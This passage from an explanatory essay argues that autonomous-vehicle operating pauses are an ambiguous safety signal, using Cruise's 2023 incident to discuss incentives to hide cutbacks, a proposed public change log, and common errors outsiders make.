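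### Why a pause is an ambiguous signal

A company is more likely to cut back when it has more hazards, and also when it looks harder for them and acts on what it finds. Three hypothetical companies illustrate this.

| Company | Hazards in a year | Share it finds and acts on | Pauses | Hazards left on the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 10 | 80 percent | 8 | 2 |
| Careless | 10 | None | 0 | 10 |
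| Overwhelmed | 40 | 20 percent | 8 | 32 |

Someone who judged these companies' safety by their number of pauses would rank the careless one first. A company with eight pauses could have two hazards remaining or 32, so the count is nearly useless without some idea of how vigilant the company is.

Hazards that outsiders find independently can help to estimate the share of hazards the company acts on. If police, riders and regulators find five hazards and the company had already acted on four, that share is probably near 80 percent, but with only five hazards it could plausibly be anything from about 30 to 99 percent. The estimate is also too high if outsiders mostly notice obvious hazards, which the company would notice too.

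Vigilance also requires finding hazards and acting on them, and Cruise was much better at finding them. A Cruise engineer identified the dragging within about six hours, but the company's leaders left the fleet running. An outsider who saw no pause in the first three weeks of October could not have told whether Cruise had found a hazard.

### Does suspicion teach companies to hide?

If the public treats every cutback as a confession, a company may lose customers by announcing one and lose nothing by hiding it. Cruise's behaviour gives this objection some support. Its communications chief advised against telling reporters about the dragging for fear of another round of coverage, and an employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing it "unless we're backed into a corner".

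Cruise got little credit for being open about remote help, either. Gizmodo called the company's transparency admirable, but its article began by saying that things kept getting worse for Cruise. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argued that the requests for remote help were not a safety issue and did not make the business unviable, which is a fairer reading. The seven companies that refused to give Senator Markey's office the same kind of figure in 2026 may have been protecting trade secrets, but Cruise's experience gave them another reason to refuse.

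Suppose announcing a cutback costs a company $2 million in lost business, while being caught hiding it costs $20 million. If money is all that matters, hiding the cutback pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent. Public suspicion raises the cost of announcing, which makes hiding more attractive unless the chance of getting caught or the penalty also rises.

A public change log could improve both sides of that calculation. Each operator would record every cutback within a few days and could later correct an entry but not delete it. Cruise's log might have looked like this.

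| Took effect | Change | Who decided | Stated reason | Condition for ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August 2023 | At most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night in San Francisco | Cruise, at the DMV's request | Recent incidents, including the fire-engine crash | The DMV finishes its investigation and Cruise takes corrective action |
| 24 October 2023 | No driverless cars in California | DMV | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation | Cruise shows that it has corrected the deficiencies |
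| 26 October 2023 | No driverless cars anywhere | Cruise | Risk estimate, the DMV's decision and public trust | Software repair; no condition stated for restoring trust |

Announcing a cutback would do a company less harm because every active company would have entries in the log, so one more would rarely be news. Hiding a cutback would be riskier because riders could compare the log with what they saw on the road. Regulators could reward prompt entries with lower penalties, much as Rule 407 already stops US courts from treating some later precautions as proof of fault. The log would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a careless company that reported nothing would still look best.

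A company could still give a false reason in the log or hide an important entry among hundreds of weather closures, though a single standing entry could cover routine storms. The log would also not have recorded Cruise's most revealing decision, the refusal to ground the fleet on 3 October, because nothing changed that day. Making companies publish such refusals might discourage engineers from proposing restrictions in writing, so a confidential report to the regulator would probably work better.

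### Errors that mislead outsiders

These mistakes are easy to make with Cruise, and most of them apply to other operators too.

- Accepting the first stated reason as complete. Cruise's email about public trust left out the risk estimate, which the company presented to NHTSA at a meeting the same day.
- Counting repeated reports as independent evidence. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget all reported that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but Cruise had been giving reporters the same statement.
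- Assuming that no cutback means no hazard.
- Using the last cause to explain the first event. GM's costs explain the closure in December 2024 quite well, but they say very little about why Cruise stopped its cars in October 2023.
- Judging earlier decisions by later documents. A rider who trusted Cruise on 4 October 2023 could not have known about the dragging, but its leaders did.
- Using an investigation to answer a question it did not examine. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars to engineers, so its finding that Cruise did not set out to mislead regulators is no evidence that the cars were safe.
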